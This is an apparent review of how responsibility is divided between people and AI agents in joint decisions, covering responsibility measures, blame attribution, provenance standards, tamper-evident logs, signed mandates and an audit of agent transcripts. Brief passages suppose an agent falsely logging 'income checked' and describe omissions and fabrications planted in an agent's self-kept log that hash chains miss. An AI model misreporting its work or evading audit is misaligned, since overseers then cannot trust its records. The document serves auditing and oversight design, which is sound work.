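The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once everything the automation did is known. In the model, this uncertainty can come only from the person. When the machine gives a classification Y and the person makes the final choice X, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose the model recommends refusing half of all applications, and the officer departs from its recommendations in 5 per cent of cases, equally often in each direction. Her decisions are evenly split, so H(X) is 1, and

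H(X | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29.

Her share is therefore about 0.29, much larger than 5 per cent, because rare departures are hard to predict. If she never departed, her share would be 0.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system that classifies targets and leaves the decision to an operator. They assumed a rational operator who knew how good the machine was. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent. The share was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person with the final say may contribute very little.

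One objection to the measure is that random behaviour raises the score. An officer who ignores the model in 10 per cent of cases and tosses a coin instead will depart from it in 5 per cent of all cases, and her share will also be 0.29. The measure counts bad departures as much as good ones. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists' final diagnoses differed from the machine's in 452 of 1,548 cases. If diagnoses and departures were evenly balanced, their share would be about 0.87, although 249 of those departures were wrong. The measure can also miss a person's influence entirely, because an officer who always did the opposite of what the model advised would score 0.

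One reply is that the measure was never about merit. A coin toss by the officer does affect who gets a loan, and the general model makes no assumption that people behave rationally. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, go further and add two measures for a single past decision. One compares the beliefs a rational person would form from all the evidence with those they would form from the system's information alone or from their own alone. It is 0 if the person's own information added nothing and 1 if the system's added nothing. The other measures how reasonable the chosen action was:

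reasonableness = e^(U(chosen action) − U(best action)),

where U is the expected benefit given what the person knew. The best action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0, so a coin toss that produced a plainly bad decision would show up here. The paper's opening example is the bank UBS, which lost over 2 billion dollars to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Ignoring a warning is more reasonable if the system often raises false alarms.

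Both measures make our officer look blameless. She never opened the payslips, so her own information added nothing and her share is 0. The draft looked plausible, so signing it was reasonable given what she knew. But her signature had a degree of responsibility of 1, and her real failing was not checking the payslips. To capture that failing, the measures would need to be calculated from the information she should have gathered.

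### Blame in sequences of decisions

An officer and an agent who handle files together all year influence each other's work. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how to divide the blame when such a team does worse than it could. It divides the shortfall, which is the gap between the best expected result and the expected result of the team's current behaviour.

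A small invented example, reduced to a single round, shows the difficulty. The officer can either trust the agent's figures and spend her time on borderline cases, or recheck every figure. The agent is currently careless. The table gives the number of correct decisions per 100 applications.

| | Careless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Officer trusts the figures | 70 | 90 |
| Officer rechecks the figures | 75 | 78 |

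The best possible result is 90, so the shortfall is 20 if she trusts the figures and 15 if she rechecks them. The Shapley value averages the gain from improving each party over every order in which the parties could be improved. If she currently trusts the figures, improving her first gains 5 and then improving the agent gains 15. Improving the agent first gains 20 and leaves nothing for her to add. Her blame is therefore the average of 5 and 0, which is 2.5, and the agent's is the average of 15 and 20, which is 17.5.

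If she rechecks instead, the same calculation gives her 6 and the agent 9. Rechecking is the best she can do with a careless agent, and it raises the team's result from 70 to 75, but it more than doubles her blame. This is because the Shapley value also depends on what would happen if the agent were careful, in which case rechecking would waste her time.

Triantafyllou and colleagues would like a method to have these properties:

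- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: parties that contribute equally receive equal blame.
- Invariance: a party that contributes nothing to the shortfall receives none.
- Performance monotonicity: a party's blame does not rise when it changes its behaviour in a way that leaves the team's result as good or better, with everyone else's behaviour fixed.

They prove that no method has all four properties. The Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity. Marginal contribution, which assigns each party blame for the improvement it could have made by changing alone, lacks efficiency. Their own method, average participation, takes every possible group of parties, divides the improvement that group could have made among the members who matter, and averages over the groups. It keeps a weaker form of performance monotonicity, and the total blame it assigns never exceeds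 the shortfall but is usually less.

| Method | Officer trusts the figures | Officer rechecks the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | officer 2.5, agent 17.5 | officer 6, agent 9 |
| Marginal contribution | officer 5, agent 20 | officer 0, agent 3 |
| Average participation | officer 5, agent 10 | officer 2.5, agent 3.5 |

Marginal contribution assigns 25 points of blame for a shortfall of 20 in one column, and 3 points for a shortfall of 15 in the other. In a simulated task where at least two of four agents had to change before anything improved, it assigned no blame to any of them. The choice of method therefore depends on what the division is for. A bank setting bonuses has good reason to insist on performance monotonicity, so that officers never lose by improving the result. A court that must allocate a whole loss needs efficiency, which means that the shares add up to the total.

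The paper also covers cases where the parties' behaviour is not fully known. Under what it calls Blackstone consistency, a party must not receive more blame merely because the evidence is incomplete. The name comes from the jurist Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In simulations, using a best guess about behaviour typically overblamed someone, and more so as uncertainty grew. A Blackstone-consistent method avoids this by giving each party the lowest blame compatible with the evidence. This protects the officer, but it also rewards a supplier for keeping poor records unless the law separately penalises missing records.

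In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) turned from responsibility for average performance to responsibility for particular outcomes. They found that redundant actions can lower a party's degree of responsibility. If the officer must click "approve" on three screens even though any one click would release the letter, each click has a degree of only 1/3. Their methods prevent a party from lowering its responsibility by adding actions that someone would have to undo.

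The 2022 paper also shows why even a perfect log may not be enough to determine how responsibility should be divided. Its method requires reconstructing what would have happened if one party had acted differently, and when behaviour is partly random, several causal models can fit the same records and give different answers. If the agent had read the income correctly, it might have drafted an approval or made some other mistake. The log contains only what the agent did, so any figure for the agent's responsibility depends partly on an assumption about how the agent works.

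### The responsibility gap

All these methods can assign part of the responsibility to the machine, which cannot pay damages or feel remorse. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no person can justly be held responsible for that part either. In his view, people are responsible for something only if they controlled it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

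This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no faulty command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. The fault need not be a defect, since learning by trial and error involves making errors. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

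*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that current AI systems cannot bear responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them. But Matthias attributed the gap to people's lack of control, not to machines taking on responsibility. Showing that a machine bears no responsibility therefore doesn't establish that any person had enough control to be responsible.

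*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) formulates the responsibility gap as a theorem about groups of people and AI agents. It sets four requirements for dividing responsibility: nobody bears any without having contributed causally, nobody's share exceeds what they could foresee, someone bears a non-trivial share, and the shares account for the whole outcome. In the paper's model, these requirements conflict once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence one another in a loop, as when an officer returns drafts and the agent revises them. Roughly, the less anyone can foresee, the smaller the share each can fairly bear, until the shares no longer add up to the whole.

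The requirement most open to dispute is that the shares be complete, which resembles efficiency in the theory of blame. Matthias gives a case in which people willingly do without completeness. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. A bank could likewise compensate wrongly refused applicants from a common fund, but nobody would then answer to them for the harm.

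Earlier work on group decisions made only by people reached a related result. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a proof by Braham and van Hees for committees that combine judgements on several criteria. If such a committee always has a member responsible for the outcome and never fragments responsibility, then one member must be dictating the decision.

Someone can be liable for a harm even when no one is to blame for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that tort liability, the duty to compensate for harm, can rest on fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The bank may therefore owe the applicant money even if no one there committed a crime. Liability also need not be proportional to causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer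 explain that the general rule in tort is all or nothing, so a claimant who shows that something was more likely than not the cause recovers in full. The doctrine of comparative responsibility instead divides the damages according to each party's contribution, which a jury decides in some courts.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent the gap through design. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments accepted it without agreeing on what it meant. They set two necessary conditions for such control, which apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules.

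Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The bank's system fails similarly if it refuses an applicant because of a swapped digit rather than an inability to repay.

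Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to meet two conditions. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the agent sometimes swaps digits but assume that officers check every figure, while the officer knows that she answers for the letters but believes the agent is reliable. None of them meets both conditions, so the system is outside meaningful human control even though an officer signs everything. She may then become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure of the wider system.

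Some critics complain that the conditions are too abstract to build from, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) responded by proposing properties that developers can design for. A deeper dispute is over which reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon used deliberately in an unlawful attack can satisfy the tracking condition, because it responds to its commander's reasons, however bad. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that the system must track normative reasons, those that actually count for or against an action, and not merely whatever motivates its user. On this stricter reading, an agent that faithfully helped a bank refuse people on illegal grounds would not be under meaningful human control. The looser reading has the advantage of keeping the bank's managers clearly responsible for what they chose to do.

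Researchers also disagree about whether a person must be involved at the moment of decision. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that responsibility can be clear even when weapons select and engage targets without a human, if people set operating limits in advance. Similarly, the bank could let the agent refuse loans by itself only when the payslips are typed and the score is far below the cut-off. An officer's share of those decisions would be 0 by Douer and Meyer's measure, but the manager who set the limits could still be responsible, provided she understood how the agent fails. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) says the task is to close a control gap by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, instead of finding someone to blame afterwards.

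Whether anyone met the tracing condition depends partly on what people understood, so drafts, scores and clicks alone cannot establish it. An auditor would also need to know who tested the agent, what they told the bank about the agent's errors, and whether that information reached the officer or the manager who set her quota.

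## Working systems that record who decided what

All of these methods for dividing responsibility start from a record of who did what, and the bank has to make that record during the work. Many recording systems build on PROV, a family of specifications that W3C published in 2013 so that organisations could exchange provenance records. PROV represents the history of a document or figure as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows.

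### The PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of point:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a figure or a printed letter. A revised version counts as a new entity.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Drafting a letter is an activity.
- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. PROV uses the word for people, organisations and software alike, so the loan officer, the bank and the drafting agent are all agents.

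Five relations are enough to describe the refused loan.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had some responsibility for an activity |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted under another's authority |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity resulted at least partly from another |

Suppose the bank's software first extracts the applicant's income from her payslips into a database record, which both the scoring model and the drafting agent then use. In a slightly simplified form of PROV's notation, the bank would record the steps like this:

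```
used(extracting, payslips)
wasGeneratedBy(income_record, extracting)
used(scoring, income_record)
wasGeneratedBy(score, scoring)
used(drafting, income_record)
used(drafting, score)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, drafting)
used(signing, draft)
wasGeneratedBy(letter, signing)
```

Next it would add who was responsible for each step, and on whose behalf:

```
wasAssociatedWith(extracting, document_reader)
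wasAssociatedWith(scoring, scoring_model)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, drafting_agent)
wasAssociatedWith(signing, loan_officer)
actedOnBehalfOf(drafting_agent, lending_manager)
actedOnBehalfOf(loan_officer, bank)
```

Finally it would add which entities came from which:

```
wasDerivedFrom(income_record, payslips)
wasDerivedFrom(score, income_record)
wasDerivedFrom(draft, income_record)
wasDerivedFrom(draft, score)
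wasDerivedFrom(letter, draft)
```

Entities can carry attributes, and the useful one here is the income, which is 43,000 in the payslips and the income record but 34,000 in the draft and the letter. To find the error, an auditor starts at the letter and follows the wasDerivedFrom arrows backwards until the income changes. It changes between the draft and the income record, so the wrong figure entered during drafting, a step the drafting agent carried out on behalf of the lending manager. The score was sound because it came from the income record, not the draft. If the income record had also contained 34,000, the error would have entered during extraction, and the auditor could have followed the arrows forwards from the income record to see that the error had reached the score too.

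W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a similar search. A blogger called Betty notices what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance graph leads her to Derek, an analyst at a chart company, and to the steps in which he grouped government data by region and drew the chart. She finds nothing wrong with those steps, so she examines the government's data and discovers that one area is missing. The provenance graph narrowed her search, but she still needed the data to find the error. Similarly, if the bank had kept its graph but deleted the payslips, an auditor could not tell whether 43,000 was right.

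The wasDerivedFrom arrows are also less certain than the others. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides when one thing derives from another. This is easy when a program copies a number from one field to another. It is harder when a language model receives a forty-page loan file and writes one paragraph, because software can log that the file was in the model's input but not which pages affected the text.

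PROV's core has no relation for approval or rejection. Users can define roles, such as "approver", and attach a plan, meaning the instructions that an agent followed. The bank could record a rejected draft as an entity that nothing derives from, but it would need its own vocabulary to record who rejected the draft and why.

### HAC-ER: provenance during an emergency

The disaster-response prototype HAC-ER queried provenance while people were still acting on the information, whereas an auditor usually queries it after the event. In *HAC-ER*, Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2015) describe a chain of decisions that begins with reports of damage from the public. Volunteers classify the reports, and a machine-learning program combines them into a map of likely emergencies and picks targets for drones to inspect. Drone operators label what they see in the video. A planning program then assigns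 responders to the confirmed targets, and a commander accepts or edits the plan.

Each component sent a PROV record to a shared store when it finished an activity. In one example, a drone operator labelled a target as infrastructure damage, and a commander confirmed a plan that relied on the label. The label turned out to be wrong, and correcting it created a new version of the target and marked the old one as invalid. A monitoring program then followed the derivations forwards from the invalid version, found the confirmed plan and alerted the commander. In pilot tests, commanders received such alerts less than a minute after the change.

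More than 100 users tried the system, and professional emergency responders assessed it. The responders said that tracking the provenance of crowd reports would significantly improve their confidence in the reports. This was their opinion of a prototype, and more confidence helps only if the reports are reliable. The paper does not compare teams that received the alerts with teams that did not, or count alerts about changes that made no difference to a plan. The map mixed real reports from the 2010 Haiti earthquake with simulated reports from responders.

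The system also performed better when users had more control over the automation. Responders were more likely to accept the planning program's assignments if a commander had first checked and modified them.

### PROV-AGENT: recording prompts and responses

The loan graph treats drafting as a single step. If the drafting agent is a language model, an auditor will want to know what instructions it received and what it wrote in reply. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended PROV to record both. Each use of a tool by an AI agent becomes an activity, which may draw on one or more calls to a language model. Each call is also an activity, which uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. The record includes the model's name, its provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. The agent's decision is an entity, so later activities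 can use it and the graph can show its effects. A programmer adds a short marker to the tool's code and a wrapper around the model call, and the software captures inputs and outputs automatically.

The demonstration concerned a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The printer builds parts layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, and a physics model simulates several ways of controlling the next one. Another program scores the options, and an agent running on the language model GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice is included in the input for the next, so one bad choice could spoil the rest of the part.

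Souza and colleagues showed that the graph could support five kinds of query:

- tracing a decision back to the original sensor data;
- listing the options, scores and stated reasoning behind it;
- retrieving the prompt and response behind a surprising decision;
- finding which later activities a decision influenced;
- finding where faulty data originated and how far it spread.

The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the real one. The query about a surprising decision assumed that someone had already noticed it. PROV-AGENT can include the versions of an agent's tools, but the software recorded only the agent's name and identifier, so a change to a tool halfway through a print could have gone unrecorded.

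A demonstration of this kind shows that software can capture prompts and link them to sensor readings, and that the resulting graph can be used to answer certain questions. To show that the graph helps investigators, researchers would have to plant errors in a workflow, give the graph to some investigators and ordinary logs to others, and compare how many errors each group found and how long they took. Souza and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary.

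Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that PROV-AGENT mainly suits language models and similar systems. The bank's scoring model has no prompt and gives no written reasons. To explain why it led to a refusal, a record needs the model's version, the exact input after any preprocessing, the score, its uncertainty, the cut-off and the action that followed. A record showing only that the refusal followed the score would not explain it, because the same score could have led to an approval if the cut-off had been lower.

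### Three kinds of provenance integrity

Even with all these details, a record might not show whether the bank applied the right rules. Salas (2026) argues in *Correct Is Not Governed* that a workflow can reach the right result on the wrong basis, and lists three things its records should establish.

Decision provenance identifies the rules and facts that governed an action, as opposed to documents that the system merely found. If G is the set of records that properly govern a case and C is the set the system cites as governing it, the citations are sound when C ⊆ G, so that every cited record belongs there. A refusal that cites last year's lending policy fails this test even if this year's policy leads to the same result. (This is not the decision-level provenance of Luthra and colleagues, which is about who proposed or approved an action.)

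Execution provenance links each task to evidence that it was completed, and a separate check must accept that evidence. An agent's statement that it verified a loan applicant's income does not count as proof. Change provenance records which decisions and tasks depend on which rules and facts. If a bank replaces its lending policy, it can use these records to find and review only the open cases that the change affects.

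Salas built MATRIX, a system that enforces all three, and compared it with more direct workflows that used the same small language model, Phi-4.

| Result | Without MATRIX | With MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the expected action, in 15 runs | 15 | 15 |
| Chose it and cited only governing records, in 15 runs | 9 | 15 |
| Closed a job although required evidence was missing, in 3 runs | 3 | 0 |
| Tasks repeated after a rule change, in 3 runs of 6 tasks each | 18 | 3 |
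| Referred a case upwards when a required type of source was missing, in 12 runs | 0 | 12 |

The first two rows are the main support for Salas's argument. A test of actions alone would have found no difference, although the direct workflow cited an irrelevant or unofficial document in six runs. The extra check raised the total number of model calls from 30 to 36. The check was also fallible. In the 15 clean runs, it ran only when the model signalled that it needed more guidance. A version that ran the check every time accepted an irrelevant exception in two of its 15 runs.

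The evaluation is small. Its 15 runs are three repetitions of five scenarios that Salas wrote, and the tests of missing evidence and of the rule change each repeat a single scenario three times. MATRIX was designed to require evidence and trace dependencies, so its perfect scores in those tests mainly confirm that the code works.

Salas's rules for what a complete case file must contain had never blocked a complete file in his own scenarios, but they failed a harder test. He tried them on 30 synthetic files that AI models in separate roles had prepared and reviewed. The reviewing models, which had not seen the rules, judged 23 files incomplete and seven complete, but MATRIX blocked all 30. After an attempted repair, it let through only three of 20 complete files in another set. A bank with such a system could turn away every properly documented applicant, because strict enforcement applies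 a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong.

### Hash chains and what they prove

These records stop being useful if someone can change them undetected. After a complaint, the bank might want to insert an entry showing that the officer had opened the payslips. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, usually with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find other data with the same fingerprint.

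In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(n, content of entry n, hₙ₋₁).

If someone changes entry 3, its content no longer matches h₃. If they recalculate h₃, it no longer matches the copy in entry 4, so they also have to recalculate entry 4 and every entry after it.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) implements this in a small software library for workflows that involve AI. The library has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. An attestation is a person's sign-off on an earlier event. Each event links to the events it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and list every event that led to it. In the loan case, the payslips would be a source and the extraction of the income would be a transformation. The score and the draft would be inferences, the refusal would be a decision, and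 the officer's signature would be an attestation.

Nakrani tampered with fresh logs 2,000 times, 500 times each by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events. Verification detected every change. As he says, the log's construction guarantees this, so the test only checks that the code implements it correctly. The timings are more informative. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add it to a plain list, but still negligible compared with a call to a language model. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

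A chain alone does not protect against whoever controls the storage. The bank could change entry 3, recalculate everything after it and present a log that passes every check. In a plain chain it could also drop the newest entries, because the shorter chain is still valid. An auditor can detect such changes if the bank anchors the log by regularly sending its latest hash to someone it does not control, such as a timestamping service. The auditor then compares the log with that copy. If the officer also digitally signs her approval with a key that only she holds, the bank can't alter the approval without invalidating her signature. AuditWeave had neither anchoring nor signatures, and Nakrani lists both as future work. Another design, *aiAuthZ* (2026), lets operators fetch the latest hash so that they can anchor it elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring evidence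 in a blockchain, a ledger that many parties share, and keeping sensitive content out of it.

An anchored hash chain proves that nobody has altered the log since the date of the anchor. It does not prove that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If the agent recorded "income checked" without checking anything, the chain preserves the false entry, and an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain.

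*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general version of this limit. Suppose the bank claims that an officer approved every refusal, and an auditor has only the bank's own log. If one refusal letter went out without approval and without an entry, the log would be identical to that of a bank that never sent the letter. No method that relies only on the log can tell the two banks apart, so none can safely confirm the claim for either, even if the log is signed and hash-chained. Disproving the claim is easier. It takes one refusal that certainly went out and a complete log of approvals with no entry for it.

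To catch omissions and fabrications in an agent's log, an auditor needs a second record that the audited party does not write. A mail gateway that handles every outgoing letter could keep one, and the auditor would check that each letter in either record also appears in the other. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. In a bank, the gateway would have to be outside the lending department's control and, for some claims, outside the bank's control.

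### Signed mandates for agents

The entry "drafting_agent acted on behalf of lending_manager" is only as trustworthy as the evidence for it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person give an agent a signed credential before it acts. Anyone dealing with the agent could then verify that it is an AI system acting for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let someone give a calendar app access to their account without sharing their password.

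A mandate for the drafting agent might name the lending manager and the agent's version. It might allow the agent to read loan files and draft refusals in one branch, forbid it to send anything, and expire at the end of the month. The manager signs it. When the agent requests a file, the file server checks the signature, the limits and the date, and records the mandate's number beside the request. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to send letters would be weaker, because the agent might not follow it and the letter system would have no record of it.

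Agents also pass work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority passed on. Some of the credentials it reviews can lose permissions but never gain them as they pass from one agent to the next. With such a credential, the drafting agent could let a document reader open one set of payslips but could not give it access to the whole archive. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that in long chains each agent may pass on a request without questioning it, so an early misunderstanding reaches the last agent uncorrected. A valid mandate at every link would not prevent this. They also want tighter control over irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than over reversible ones, such as drafting it.

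If the manager withdraws the mandate at noon, a credential she signed that morning still carries a valid signature, so the receiving system has to check the mandate's current status. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that does this each time someone relies on the authority. It looks up agents in the same versioned record that governs the organisation's human delegates, checks limits both per transaction and in total, and issues a credential that works only once. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a system that works out an agent's authority again at each check instead of reading it from a credential. Both approaches depend on the record of authority being up to date and available.

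A mandate covers a type of action, but the bank may also need proof that someone approved one particular letter. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented firm that requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before an agent sends it. For one email, the authorisation server recorded that a user had approved the recipient and the attachment's hash, and four seconds later the mail gateway delivered an email that matched both. For another, the user had clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server had no record of an approval. The second email broke the policy because the only evidence of consent was a record written by the agent's own interface. Zhao and colleagues quote a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force that also treats such confirmations as insufficient "by themselves".

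Tying the approval to a hash also lets the letter system block a letter that changed after it was approved. If the officer approves a draft with the right income and the agent then regenerates the letter with the wrong one, the hashes won't match. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's protocol for payments by agents uses the same idea, with the user signing a mandate bound to the contents of the transaction. These methods don't show what the person understood when approving.

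### What a record of a joint decision should contain

The following list combines what Alnasir, Salas, and Zhao and colleagues require with the person's first judgement, which the reliance patterns need.

| Field | Entry for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Case and step numbers | One number that links the score, draft, approval and posted letter |
| Inputs | Hash and version of the payslips, and the income the software extracted |
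| Participants | Officer's account, and versions and settings of the model and agent |
| Authority | Mandate number, who granted it, its limits and its status at the time |
| Rules | Version of the lending policy and the cut-off in force |
| Proposal | Score, its uncertainty, the prompt and the full draft |
| First judgement | Officer's own view before seeing the draft, if she formed one |
| Material viewed | Whether she opened the payslips before signing |
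| Response | Approval, rejection or correction, any objections, and the hash of the exact draft |
| Stated reasons | What the officer and agent gave as their reasons, marked as statements |
| Action and confirmation | Letter sent, with the mail gateway's own record |
| Later changes | Corrections, appeals and anything that made an input invalid |
| Integrity | Time, writer of the entry, previous hash and signature |

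Ordinary logs often leave out details that matter. Zhao and colleagues note that the draft internet standard sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record. These include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent requested a letter, but not the recipient or the income. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, but does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

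Hashes take up little space, at 32 bytes each in AuditWeave, but prompts, drafts and files take up more. Storing only a file's hash saves space and keeps the file's private data out of the log, but an auditor then has to get the original file from somewhere else and can use the hash only to confirm that it is the right one. The hash may still reveal the data. Someone who knew that an entry contained only an annual income could hash every plausible income until one matched, unless the bank had added a secret random value before hashing.

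The bank may also need to erase an applicant's data for privacy reasons without breaking a log that nobody may change. The *aiAuthZ* design stores personal content in encrypted form and calculates the chain from hashes of that content. After the retention period, the operator wipes the encrypted content and logs the erasure, and the chain can still be verified. An auditor can then prove that the bank refused the application on a certain day, but can no longer check whether the income figure was right. The bank therefore has to keep the content for at least as long as the applicant can complain.

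A complete record can also be too long to read. AuditWeave shortens it by showing only the events behind one conclusion, one line each. Salas tested summaries as an alternative. A language model had to identify the records behind a correction in a history of about 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), which was too long to fit in the space available. Given a summary written by another model, it succeeded in 0 to 7 of 40 runs, depending on which model wrote the summary. Given about 5,600 tokens of relevant records selected by a query, it succeeded in all 40. The test used a model as the reader and a synthetic history, so people might do better or worse, but a summary can evidently omit links that an auditor needs.

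The fields about the officer are the most intrusive. Recording whether she opened the payslips helps show whether she could have changed the outcome, but a system that tracks this can also track how fast she works. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent log keep only the fields needed to settle the claim, with limits on access and retention. To check a claim that officers review incomes, the bank could record whether she opened the payslips before signing, without recording her screen.

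## Audits that reconstruct decisions from logs and transcripts

Even if the bank filled in every field of such a record, someone would still have to use it to work out how a particular refusal came about. Researchers have begun to try this with real work, mostly in laboratories and software development, where people and agents leave long written records.

### Three X-ray experiments

The beamline study by Luthra and colleagues is the most detailed attempt at such an audit. Its three experiments took more than 50 hours of active work at a synchrotron in New York State. An X-ray beam mapped films of nanoparticles, and after each measurement the system chose where to point the beam next. One scientist gave directions in ordinary language. A lead agent turned them into tasks for four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the scattering patterns, guided the choice of positions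 and drew live plots. The transcripts contain 4,794 messages.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the auditing, following fixed written definitions. It worked in five stages:

1. Labelling messages. Two raters (the same model with differently worded instructions) gave each message a main intent, such as idea, decision, finding, correction, question or status. They could not see who had sent it.
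2. Extracting events. One message can contain several contributions, so two separate passes listed every idea, decision, finding and correction in it. If only one pass found an event, two of three further checks had to confirm it. A repeated idea counted once, for whoever raised it first.
3. Linking events. A decision could take up an idea or rely on a finding. A correction pointed to the wrong claim, to the message that caught it and to the message that reported the repair.
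4. Finding how each was settled. The pipeline searched forwards from each idea for the message that adopted, deferred or declined it, and then for any later reversal.
5. Building chains. The transcripts include the agents' edits to program files, so the pipeline could connect an idea to a decision, the decision to a change in the code, and the change to a result.

One such chain began when the scientist noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent agreed and asked the analysis agent to plot the measurement over its neighbours. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak. The agent then looked at the plot, saw roughly where the peak was and wrote a second script that located it. The team then used that peak to steer the beam.

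### Who contributed what

The scientist's share of the work depends heavily on what one counts. Each range below covers the three experiments.

| Measure | Scientist | Lead agent | Specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written, in tokens | under 1% | 74–86% | 14–25% |
| Messages sent | 16–19% | 67–72% | 11–17% |
| Ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% | 22–31% |
| Decisions made | 31–38% | 53–58% | 8–11% |
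| Other participants' ideas settled | 51–55% | 35–44% | 5–10% |
| Errors caught | 9–20% | 41–48% | 33–51% |

The fifth row leaves out cases where participants decided on their own ideas, as the lead agent often did. When an idea needed someone else's verdict, the scientist gave that verdict slightly more often than all the agents combined. An audit that measured contribution by volume of text would have missed this almost completely.

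The scientist's apparent share of the ideas also depends on whether we count messages or events. The scientist wrote 58 to 72 per cent of the messages that were mainly about an idea, but proposed only about a fifth of the ideas, because the lead agent's long reports contained many proposals. In the third experiment, the lead agent sent 42 messages that were mainly about an idea and proposed 283 ideas.

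About half of all decisions (44 to 52 per cent) drew on another participant's input. Most of that input was ideas, and links to findings or corrections were much rarer. The pipeline found no link to anything earlier for 10 to 15 per cent of decisions. The scientist's ideas led to code edits more often (48 to 61 per cent) than the lead agent's (36 to 45 per cent) or the specialist agents' (25 to 30 per cent).

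These percentages don't measure shares of responsibility, because the audit counts each decision once, whether it renamed a file or changed the aim of the experiment. The transcripts also don't usually show what the scientist would have chosen before reading the lead agent's proposal, so nobody could sort these decisions into reliance patterns.

### Errors and the minimum step

Between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved more than one participant in making, catching or repairing the error. One participant did all three in only 7 to 13 per cent. The lead agent introduced 45 to 61 per cent of the errors, more than any other participant, and caught many of them itself. The audit identified 21 errors that the scientist introduced, such as naming the wrong data folder, and the agents caught 19 of them.

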